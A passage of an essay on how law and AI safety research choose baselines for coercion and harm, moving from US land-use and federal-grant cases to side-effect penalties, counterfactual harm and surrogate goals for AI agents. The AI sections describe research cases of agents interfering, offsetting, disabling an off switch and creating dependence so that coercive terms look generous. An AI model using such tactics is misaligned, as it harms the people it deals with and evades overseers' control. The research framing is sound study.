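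### Strict rules adopted so that people will pay to escape them

Courts have been much more suspicious of governments that bargain over land. James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace a beachfront bungalow in California with a larger house. The state's Coastal Commission would permit it only if they let the public walk along their beach. The Commission argued that the new house would help block the view of the ocean from the road.

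In *Nollan v. California Coastal Comm'n* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Commission could not make a building permit conditional on the Nollans letting the public walk on their beach. Justice Scalia accepted that the Commission might refuse a permit to protect the view of the ocean from the road, or require the Nollans to provide a public viewing spot, which would serve the same purpose. But letting people walk on the beach did not help anyone see the ocean from the road. Unless a condition serves the same purpose as the ban, he wrote, the restriction is "an out-and-out plan of extortion". He compared it to a law against shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre that exempts anyone who pays the state $100.

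In a footnote, Scalia predicted that if governments could trade in this way, they would adopt strict building rules in order to waive them in return for other things they wanted. He expected those rules to end up protecting less than milder ones that could not be traded away. Suppose a council thinks that houses by the sea should be no taller than eight metres. If it can trade exemptions, it has a reason to set the limit at five metres and then let owners who give up a strip of beach build to ten, two metres higher than it thought houses should be.

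Justice Brennan's dissent argued that the condition was a reasonable response to growing private development along the coast. He added that the Nollans had notice, because the Commission had imposed similar conditions on their neighbours for years. The majority answered that the Commission could not have taken the easement from the previous owners without paying, so those owners passed their full rights on to the Nollans. It also said that permission to build on one's own land is not a government benefit. The majority's baseline was therefore the Nollans' full rights as owners, which the Commission's years of similar demands had not reduced.

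*Nollan* requires a link between the condition and the reason for refusing the permit, and *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a requirement of proportion. Florence Dolan wanted to nearly double the size of her plumbing supply store in Oregon and pave a car park. The city asked her to give up about a tenth of her land for a floodplain greenway and a path for cyclists and pedestrians. Both demands were linked to the project, since paving increases runoff and a bigger shop attracts traffic. But the city had found only that the path "could" offset some of the 435 extra trips a day it expected. Five justices held that a city must show "rough proportionality" between what it demands and the harm the project would do, with findings about the particular property. Justice Stevens, in dissent, objected to placing the burden of proof on the city.

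A judge can apply these requirements without asking what anyone intended. She identifies the harm that would justify refusing the permit, checks whether the condition reduces that harm, and compares the size of the condition with the size of the harm. Whether the council set its five-metre limit out of greed or because it sincerely prefers low houses, it can waive the limit only in exchange for something that offsets the harm from tall houses, so a strict limit doesn't help it obtain any of the beach.

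The council could still choose its stated reason more carefully. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Rejects State Rule on Beach Access*, Scalia suggested that the state could demand a path if the new building would keep the public from the shore. An agency that wants paths therefore has an incentive to write findings about access instead of views. *Dolan* makes this harder because the city has to support its findings with evidence about the particular project.

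Agencies could also try to get around the rule by changing their wording. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his land in Florida and offered to leave about 11 acres undeveloped. The water district wanted him to build on only one acre, or else pay for work on public wetlands several miles away. He refused, and the district denied the permit. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the two requirements apply even when the government denies the permit. Otherwise, an agency could escape them by saying "no, unless" instead of "yes, if". The justices agreed unanimously on that point but split five to four over whether the requirements also cover demands for money. Justice Kagan, writing for the dissenters, feared that applying them to money would put ordinary local fees at risk, and doubted that the district had made a definite demand.

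*Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) concerned a traffic fee of $23,420, set by a general schedule, that George Sheetz had to pay to put a prefabricated house on his land. The Court held unanimously that the requirements also apply to conditions imposed by a legislature. It left open whether a fee for a whole class of properties needs the same individual findings as in *Dolan*. In 2025 a California appeal court upheld Sheetz's fee, relying on the county's general study of traffic costs.

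The link requirement can also hurt the people it protects. Elhauge points out that a government may value a public beach as much as an ocean view, even though the two are unrelated. If it can't ask for the beach, it may refuse the permit, which is worse for an owner who would gladly have made the trade. Elhauge would therefore ask whether the government would have refused an unconditional permit. But a judge would then have to work out the government's real preferences, which the link requirement allows judges to avoid.

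Elhauge's test also had trouble with price when two parties can deal only with each other. A proportion requirement limits the price to what access costs the person who grants it. The requirement gives the following results for the road operator, who demands tasks worth 36 to him.

| Case | What providing access costs the operator | Result for tasks worth 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked access | nothing | excessive |
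| Ended favour | nothing | excessive |
| Neglect | the cost of repairs | acceptable only if repairs cost about that much |
| Dependence | the cost of running the shuttle | depends on that cost |
| Cost-saving | 10 | excessive, though a demand worth 10 would pass |

The rule would let the cost-saving operator recover his 10 but not use the closure to get much more. It would also allow a toll that covers upkeep. But it is far too strict for private owners in general, since it would stop any seller from charging more than cost. It suits governments because we don't expect them to profit from the power to refuse permits.

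Private law sometimes comes closer to addressing a baseline set in advance. In *Hochman v. Zigler's*, a landlord had said he would accept the buyer of a departing tenant's business as his new tenant, then refused unless the departing tenant gave him 45% of the sale price. The landlord was free to choose his tenants, but the court would not enforce the deal. In *Post v. Jones*, the captains of three whaling ships had bought the cargo of a fourth, stranded in the Arctic in 1849, for very little. The Supreme Court set the sale aside because the stranded crew had no other buyer and salvage at the usual legal rate would still have been very profitable. Although nobody had stranded the ship deliberately, the Court could correct the price because salvage law already supplied one.

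### Federal money that states had come to rely on

Congress can't order American states to adopt its policies, but it can pay them to. In 1984 it told the transport secretary to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, where 19-year-olds could buy weak beer, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), seven justices upheld the law. They considered the drinking age closely enough related to safe travel, and the sum at stake, less than half of 1% of the state's budget, too small to compel the state. Justice O'Connor, one of two dissenters, thought Congress could attach conditions about how states built their highways but not about who could drink.

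The Affordable Care Act of 2010 put much more at risk. It required states to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. The federal government would pay nearly all the extra cost. A state that refused could lose both the new money and its existing Medicaid money. The existing money alone made up more than 10% of an average state's budget. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found this coercive, and Chief Justice Roberts called it "a gun to the head". The Court ruled that Congress could withhold the new funds from a state that refused, but not the existing ones.

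The Court therefore used the funding that states already received as its baseline. Like the resident who gave up her own transport for the free shuttle, the states had organized a large part of their public services around something Congress never had to give them. Congress had even reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" the programme, but Roberts replied that no state could have expected that right to cover so large a change.

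Elhauge argues that the baseline was predictive. Congress was legally free to withhold both the old money and the new, but Roberts treated only the loss of the old money as a penalty. That makes sense if he was asking what Congress would have done without the condition, because hardly anyone in Congress wanted to abolish Medicaid. But a historical baseline gives the same result, because the states already had the old money. The two baselines would give different results only if Congress had already been planning to end the programme.

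Justice Ginsburg, dissenting on this point, in effect described how to manipulate the baseline. Congress could have repealed Medicaid first and then offered states a new, larger programme on its own terms. She took this to show that the ruling made no sense. Roberts answered that practical constraints would have made repeal very difficult, which is probably true of a programme with tens of millions of patients. That answer gives states no protection when the programme is a small grant that few voters have heard of. Elhauge's better answer is that a repeal carried out only to make states accept the new terms would be contrived too.

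The government had also argued that the expansion was too generous to be coercive. Four conservative justices replied in a joint opinion that if states really saw it as a gain, Congress would not have needed to threaten them. Elhauge adds that, a year after the ruling, fourteen states had turned the expansion down.

A limit on the size of the threatened loss gives states only partial protection. Courts have allowed a threat to 0.5% of a state's budget and forbidden a threat to 10%, but they have not said where between the two the limit falls. If courts judged each condition separately, Congress could put the same 10% at risk by attaching twenty conditions to twenty different grants, each worth 0.5% of the budget.

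### Health data for a discount

Many American employers reduce the health insurance costs of workers who fill in medical questionnaires or take health tests. Disability and genetic privacy laws let employers collect this information only if workers give it voluntarily. In guidance from 2000, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, called a programme voluntary if the employer neither required workers to take part nor penalized those who didn't. Applying this test requires a baseline to distinguish a penalty from a missed reward.

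The employer sets that baseline. If insurance for one worker costs $6,000 a year and she pays $1,200 of it, her employer could keep her share the same and pay her $1,800 for her medical details. Or it could raise everyone's share to $3,000 and give an $1,800 discount to workers who share their details. Accepting leaves her $1,800 better off than refusing in both cases. The payment looks like a reward, but the discount hides a penalty because workers who refuse pay $1,800 more than before.

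In 2016 the EEOC stopped trying to distinguish rewards from penalties. Its new rules allowed either kind of incentive, up to 30% of the cost of insuring the worker alone. The limit applies to what Feinberg called pressure, so an employer can't get around it by calling a penalty a reward. But setting the limit still requires deciding how much pressure is too much.

AARP, an organization that represents older Americans, challenged the rules, and Judge John Bates decided *AARP v. EEOC* in 2017. He held that the EEOC had not adequately explained why participation remains voluntary with an incentive of 30%, but he did not decide that such an incentive makes it involuntary. The agency had borrowed the figure from another health insurance law, which was not about whether people disclose their medical details freely, and it had not properly considered what such sums mean to low-paid workers. Bates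 did not choose a baseline of his own or examine how employers set the amount that workers pay if they refuse. He later cancelled the incentive rules from the start of 2019. In 2021 the EEOC proposed allowing only trivial incentives, such as a water bottle, in most programmes, but it withdrew the proposal within weeks.

### Berman's case for doing without a baseline

Mitchell Berman has applied his account of wrongful threats, which needs no baseline, to government benefits. In *Coercion, Compulsion, and the ACA*, Berman (2012) says it explains how an offer can be coercive even when the state had no duty to provide the benefit. A judge imagines that the recipient has refused the offer and the government has withheld the benefit, then asks why the government would withhold it. If its purpose would be to burden the use of a constitutional right, withholding the benefit is a penalty, and threatening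 a penalty is presumptively unconstitutional.

The city that pays tenants to keep quiet about the mayor fails this test. A tenant who criticizes the mayor still needs housing as much as before, so the city would be cutting her off for her criticism. An arts council that funds a Shakespeare festival would pass if it refused to pay a company that insisted on performing something else, because its purpose would be to save money for Shakespeare, not to punish other plays.

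The city gains nothing by cancelling the grant and waiting a year, because the judge doesn't compare the refusal with any earlier or normal situation. But the city can hide its purpose. Elhauge objects that purpose is hard to identify in a legislature whose members vote for different reasons, and that Berman doesn't define what would rebut the presumption. Still, the two often agree. Elhauge cites Berman as reaching a conclusion similar to Roberts's finding that the threat to existing Medicaid money had no purpose except to force states to sign up.

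Berman's argument has become more relevant since the Trump administration began using federal grants to demand changes from universities, cities and states. Defenders of these conditions say that nobody has a right to a grant. *Mitchell Berman on Conditional Federal Grants and the Constitution* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) uses his work to argue that the Constitution can still forbid conditions that undermine constitutional rights.

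Some judges agreed in 2025. The administration had frozen more than $2 billion in research grants after Harvard University rejected its demands about hiring, admissions and governance. In September a federal judge in Boston, Allison Burroughs, held that the freeze violated the university's freedom of speech. The administration said it was fighting antisemitism, but she found little connection between that aim and the research it had stopped funding. The weak connection was evidence of an improper purpose, so Berman's question and the one from *Nollan* led to the same result.

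The same month, a federal judge in Rhode Island, William Smith, ruled against conditions that required states to help with immigration enforcement to receive disaster and emergency funds. He found the conditions coercive because the states depended on the money and could not replace it from their own revenue. He also found them too loosely related to the purpose of the grants. Both were trial court decisions, which do not bind other courts.

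### Dropping coercion from the law

Some scholars think judges should stop asking whether anyone was coerced. Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, argues that "coercion" has no reasonably definite legal meaning and distracts courts from what matters. An Oregon statute, for example, defines coercion as compelling or *inducing* someone to act through fear of physical injury, among other harms. Wright says this definition, read literally, could cover a person who commits mass murder to avoid a punch on the shoulder. Excluding that case would require a standard for how much people ought to resist, which the statute doesn't contain.

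He finds similar gaps when defendants plead coercion as an excuse. In one case, a man said he robbed banks because a gang leader threatened to kill his relatives over a drug debt. Courts excuse such a defendant only if he had no reasonable opportunity to avoid the danger, but they do not say how far back to look. He may have had no way out by the time of the robberies but many before he borrowed from the gang. This is the same problem as choosing where to begin the history of the road, and judges could reach either verdict by moving the starting point.

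Wright's examples show that the word "coercion" does not decide cases by itself, but judges may still need the idea. Even if they asked directly how serious the threatened harm and the crime were, and what else the defendant could have done, they would still have to choose a date from which to count his alternatives.

Constitutional lawyers have made more specific proposals. Cass Sunstein would abandon the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, partly because he rejects the obvious baselines, including the historical one and the one based on what the government could lawfully do. Philip Hamburger thinks a recipient's consent is irrelevant, because the people limit their government through the Constitution and no individual can lift those limits by agreeing to a deal. He would strike down every condition that requires someone to give up a constitutional right.

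Under Hamburger's rule, a government gains nothing by worsening the fallback first, because the deal would be invalid whatever the fallback. Elhauge objects that the rule would also forbid bargains that leave both sides better off. It would rule out plea bargains, for example, because every defendant who pleads guilty gives up the right to a trial. The rule would have protected Hayes from the prosecutor's threat, but it would also stop a defendant facing a life sentence on a charge brought in good faith from accepting five years instead.

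## Writing the test into the rules of an artificial agent

Someone who programs an artificial agent usually has to choose a baseline in advance, in a form that a computer can calculate, while a judge can wait for a case before choosing one. Since about 2018, researchers have been choosing baselines for agents for a different purpose, to stop them from causing needless damage while they do a job.

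Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. If the designer rewards a robot only for crossing a room quickly, it will break a vase that stands in its way, because nothing in the reward mentions vases. Nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

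total reward = task reward − *β* × (distance between the actual state and the baseline state).

The number *β* sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable *β*, the robot walks around the vase but still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette. The designer has to choose a baseline and a way to measure distance from it, and either choice can give the agent an incentive to behave badly.

### Three baselines and their faults

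The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when someone switched the agent on. Its fault is *interference*, meaning that the agent tries to stop changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. With two of the three measures of distance from the baseline that they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt.

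The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. However, this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Under the inaction baseline, the vase is broken. With five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

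The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step. Both outcomes include the effects of everything it did earlier. The agent is therefore penalized for each change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later, and the vase stayed safe under all eight versions of the penalty.

This baseline also needs a forecast. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the end of that step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two predicted futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from the start. Even with the forecast, the comparison leaves out the agent's earlier effects once it has been penalized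 for them. This baseline is close to the recipient's situation just before a proposal, which was the easiest baseline for the road operator to change.

### The blocked track and the neglected track

These penalties are meant for side effects such as broken vases, and Krakovna and colleagues do not apply them to coercion. To try them on the road cases, we can assume that an artificial agent runs the operator's business and earns what he would earn, and that the distance is the number of units by which the resident's welfare falls short of the baseline. The last three columns of the table show that distance before it is multiplied by *β*.

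| Case | Step | Her welfare | Starting state | Agent never acted | Doing nothing at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked access | March: barrier goes up | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| | April: she buys back half | 65 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| | May: she buys back the rest | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| | June: nothing changes | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Neglect | March: track has decayed | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| | April: she pays for half the repair | 65 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
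| | May: she pays for the rest | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | June: nothing changes | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In the blocked-access case, the starting-state and inaction baselines give the same results. The agent incurs a penalty every month while the resident is below 100. It could end the penalty by opening the track and releasing her from the tasks, so it still has a reason to give back what it took. The tasks bring in 31 a month after the cost of the barrier, and the monthly penalty is 30 × *β*, so a *β* only slightly above 1 is enough to make the scheme unprofitable.

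The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent once, in March. In April, doing nothing would leave the resident at 60, so an offer that brings her to 65 carries no penalty. From June onwards the agent collects its 31 a month without penalty, and it would lose that income by opening the track. The forecast does not help much, because it takes a weighted average over future steps, and the resident would be 40 short in every one.

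A single penalty can still deter the agent if it is large enough. Suppose the agent values each month 1% less than the month before. The whole scheme is then worth about 3,046 to it before penalties, so *β* would have to exceed 76. At that level the agent would also refuse many useful jobs that slightly inconvenience someone. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans describe a similar difficulty in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). Where small actions have large, unpredictable effects, a penalty strong enough to prevent real damage also stops the agent from acting at all.

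Giving back the track is a form of offsetting, the behaviour that the stepwise baseline was supposed to remove. Lindner and colleagues point out that offsetting is sometimes what we want. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise baseline with a forecast penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Lindner and colleagues conclude that existing baselines either allow both good and bad offsetting or remove both, and that researchers need a new one.

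In the neglect case, the starting-state baseline gives a different result from the other two. It penalizes the agent for decay the agent did not cause, which gives the agent a reason to repair the track for free. That would suit a contractor whose job is to maintain the track. But the same agent would have a reason to prevent any change that left the resident worse off, including a council closing the track because it needed the land for a hospital. Under the inaction and stepwise baselines, the agent can let the track decay and sell the repairs without incurring a penalty.

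An agent that used to maintain the track can also stop without a penalty on those two baselines. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step, so an agent that stops the upkeep does what the stepwise baseline assumes. The other baseline assumes the agent never acted, and the track would have decayed in that case too.

The stepwise baseline gives an odder result for the free shuttle in the dependence case. If the agent predicts that the resident will give up her own transport, it is penalized for this loss when it starts the shuttle, because its forecast shows her stranded if it then does nothing. Withdrawing the shuttle later counts as doing nothing, so the agent has no remaining reason to keep it running.

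### How an agent or its owner could move these baselines

Measuring distance by the resident's welfare made the test stricter than the published versions. Krakovna and colleagues mainly use *relative reachability*, which measures how much harder it has become for the agent to bring about various states of the world:

distance = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0),

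where *R*(*x*, *s*) is how easily the agent can get from situation *x* to state *s*. An agent that puts up a barrier can take it down again whenever it likes. If *R* ignores how long this takes, every state is as reachable as before and the distance is zero. The resident has lost her track, but the agent has lost nothing. This kind of measure therefore suits damage that nobody can undo, and it fits badly with a proposer who wants to keep a thing intact so that he can sell it back.

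It also matters whether the measure counts only losses or all changes. If it counts all changes, then on the stepwise baseline an agent that finds the resident at 60 is penalized 40 for opening the track freely, but only 5 for selling half of it back. Counting only losses avoids this, but it had a drawback in another simulation, where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. On the inaction baseline, agents penalized for all changes in what they could reach or achieve left the switch alone, while those penalized only for losses disabled it.

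An owner can move the baseline by restarting the agent. Suppose the operator installs a new agent in April, when the barrier is already up. The resident is at 60 when the new agent starts, and she would also be at 60 if it never acted. The new agent can sell the track back without a penalty under any of the three baselines. An owner who replaces his software every month would reset the comparison each time, perhaps without meaning to. To prevent this, a rule would have to treat successive agents working for the same owner as one proposer.

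Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed period and compares it with doing nothing for that period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door behind it, but no reason to reverse changes from long ago. They worry that such reversals could do serious harm, since other people may have made decisions based on those changes. This worry is sensible if someone has built houses on the old track. But with a period of six months, an agent that put up a barrier in March would be penalized for it only until September, when a new comparison would begin with the barrier in place, so the agent could escape the penalty by waiting.

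Doing nothing may also be a terrible baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the agent driving it does nothing. Measured against a crash, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee over the passenger. Nobody planned the danger in this example, but an agent could create a similar one by making people so dependent on it that even a short interruption would be a disaster. Almost any terms it then demanded would look generous. A designer could instead use a safe default as the baseline, such as following the road, but Lindner and colleagues note that writing one takes expert knowledge and is not always feasible.

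### Definitions of harm that need a default

Other researchers have tried to define harm itself precisely enough for a computer. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the idea that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a *default action*, which the user of the definition has to supply. For a known outcome with no uncertainty, the definition comes to

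harm = max(0, her welfare under the default action − her actual welfare).

If the alternative outcome is uncertain, they take an average over what might have happened.

They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive. With no treatment as the default, the first treatment does no harm, while the second kills some patients who would otherwise have recovered, amounting to 10% of all patients. An agent can take this into account by maximizing welfare − *λ* × harm, where a larger *λ* makes it more reluctant to cause harm.

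The result depends on the default. Richens and colleagues describe a doctor who fails to give a treatment that the guidelines require, and a passer-by who has no duty to treat anyone and does nothing. The patient dies in both cases. They choose treatment as the default for the doctor, so she has harmed the patient, and no treatment as the default for the passer-by, so he has not. Choosing defaults the same way in the neglect case gives the same verdicts as Wertheimer's test, with the contractor doing 40 units of harm and the neighbour none. But someone has to decide who had the duty before the formula can give these verdicts.

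In the blocked-access case, the April offer leaves the resident 5 better off than no offer would, but 35 worse off than taking the barrier down would. The judge could use either comparison. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and leave the choice to the practitioner. They also consider avoiding the choice by taking the greatest harm over every possible default, but reject this approach for their own examples. Under it, anyone who could have given the resident something and didn't would have harmed her.

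Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility* instead, which is a level of welfare. On their definition, an act harms someone when:

- the outcome leaves her below the default utility;
- the act, compared with some alternative, causes this outcome and not a better one.

They call the harm *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have left her worse off.

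One of their examples resembles the ended-favour case. Batman thinks of giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. Robin had no reason to expect clubs, so the default is that he gets none, and Batman has not harmed him. But suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his caddy, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. The default could then be that Robin gets the clubs, in which case Batman harms him by keeping them. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but perhaps not one in Europe.

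By this reasoning, years of free travel on the link road could set the resident's default at 100, and closing it would harm her. But if the default follows custom, the operator could lower it by waiting, as he could with the predictive baseline. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They regard this as an advantage, because people who disagree about harm can at least trace their disagreement to the default.

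Whether a harm is strict also depends on which alternatives are listed. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is about to hit a stationary one. Its manufacturer has allowed it only to carry on or steer into the safety fence in such cases. It steers into the fence and injures its driver, Bob, but carrying on would have injured him more, so the harm is not strict. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered safely around the obstacle. If we add alerting Bob as a third action and believe him, the harm becomes strict.

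The road operator could use the manufacturer's defence. If his agent can only make the offer or stay silent in April, the offer does the resident no strict harm, even with her default set at 100, because silence would leave her with 60. If the agent can also take the barrier down, the offer does strict harm. Whoever writes the list of actions can therefore change the verdict without changing the default.

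London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, describe a person's situation by what she can do and be. In their model, her freedom is the set of lives open to her, given the resources she can obtain and the ways she can use them. They hold that everyone has a right to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life. They list coercion among the ways an AI system can wrong the people it deals with, along with deception, exploitation, domination and unjustified paternalism.

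Under this model, a judge would say that the barrier shrinks the set of lives open to the resident and that the operator's offers restore parts of it at a price. London and Heidari object to putting everything in a person's life on one scale, as the 100 units do. If the track was her only way to reach a doctor, cheaper shopping might not make up for losing it. Their minimum, like McGregor's threshold of serious evils, gives less guidance about losses above it.

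They also count information as a resource, including information about job openings. This makes the model useful for recommender systems, which select what each user sees. Suppose a recommender hides every route to work except the operator's road and then shows the resident his terms. She cannot choose a route she doesn't know about. An observer who compared his terms only with the options on her screen would think they were the best available. The judge would have to ask what the recommender left out and whether its owner gained from the omission.

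### Rules in words and the recognition of threats

Developers write many of the rules for large language models in ordinary language. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists coercion, fraud and deception as signs that someone is gaining power illegitimately. It also tells Claude to appeal to people's self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. In a 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI says it will not allow people to use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Neither document defines coercion or gives a baseline for telling a threat from an offer. An agent selling half the track in April could accurately appeal to the resident's self-interest, since she gains 5 by accepting. To object to the sale, the agent would have to take the barrier into account.

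An agent may also have to recognize a threat against it. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, studied a defence that depends on this. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business owner unless he leaves the local market. The owner can give his agent a *surrogate goal*, so that it cares about preventing the rival from burning $100 as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the owner loses nothing. Unlike a reputation for always refusing, a surrogate goal does not make the rival worse off, so the rival has less reason to resist it.

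The defence works only if the agent responds to the burning of money exactly as it would to the ordinary threat. To test this, Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and people corrected. Each had an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat that cost the threatener the same amount, and a pointless threat, for example to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They compared four methods:

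- telling the model about the surrogate goal in its instructions;
- fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples;
- asking it in three separate steps to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation;
- using the same three steps with a model fine-tuned to translate.

Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, with the three-step method just behind, and plain instructions did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, which left usable three-step answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old when the study appeared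 in April 2026, so the ranking of the methods is probably more informative than the exact figures.

In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions to ignore threats that would not hurt the user. They suggest that such threats are rare in training text, so a model may reasonably assume that a threatener has picked something the target cares about. But an agent that responds to the wording of a threat, without considering how refusal would leave its user, will also be easy to mislead with a threat worded as an offer.

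The detection step describes a coercive threat as one agent intimidating another to gain something, but it specifies no baseline. Another set of instructions gives examples of effective threats, including an employee who will join a competitor unless he gets a raise. He is not threatening his employer under Wertheimer's test if he is free to leave, and he may only be giving a warning under Elhauge's. This makes little difference to the study, which tests whether a model responds in the same way to two versions of a threat, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who used the same instructions to decide which proposals are coercive.

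The study compares ordinary, surrogate and pointless threats, along with situations that contain no threat. It does not compare a threatener who announces a harm with one who has already done it. The scenario-drafting instructions specify background that gives no hint of a threat, followed by the threat itself. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread rumours about him unless he buys a listing in its directory, so the rumours would start only after he refused.

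A surrogate goal could in principle cover the harder case too. Suppose the road operator, instead of paying 5 a month to keep a barrier in place, begins burning 5 a month in March. In April he offers to burn only half as much if the resident performs a task. Her agent should treat this like an offer to sell back half the track. But his April message only offers to burn less and makes no threat, so the agent would have to know when and why he started burning.
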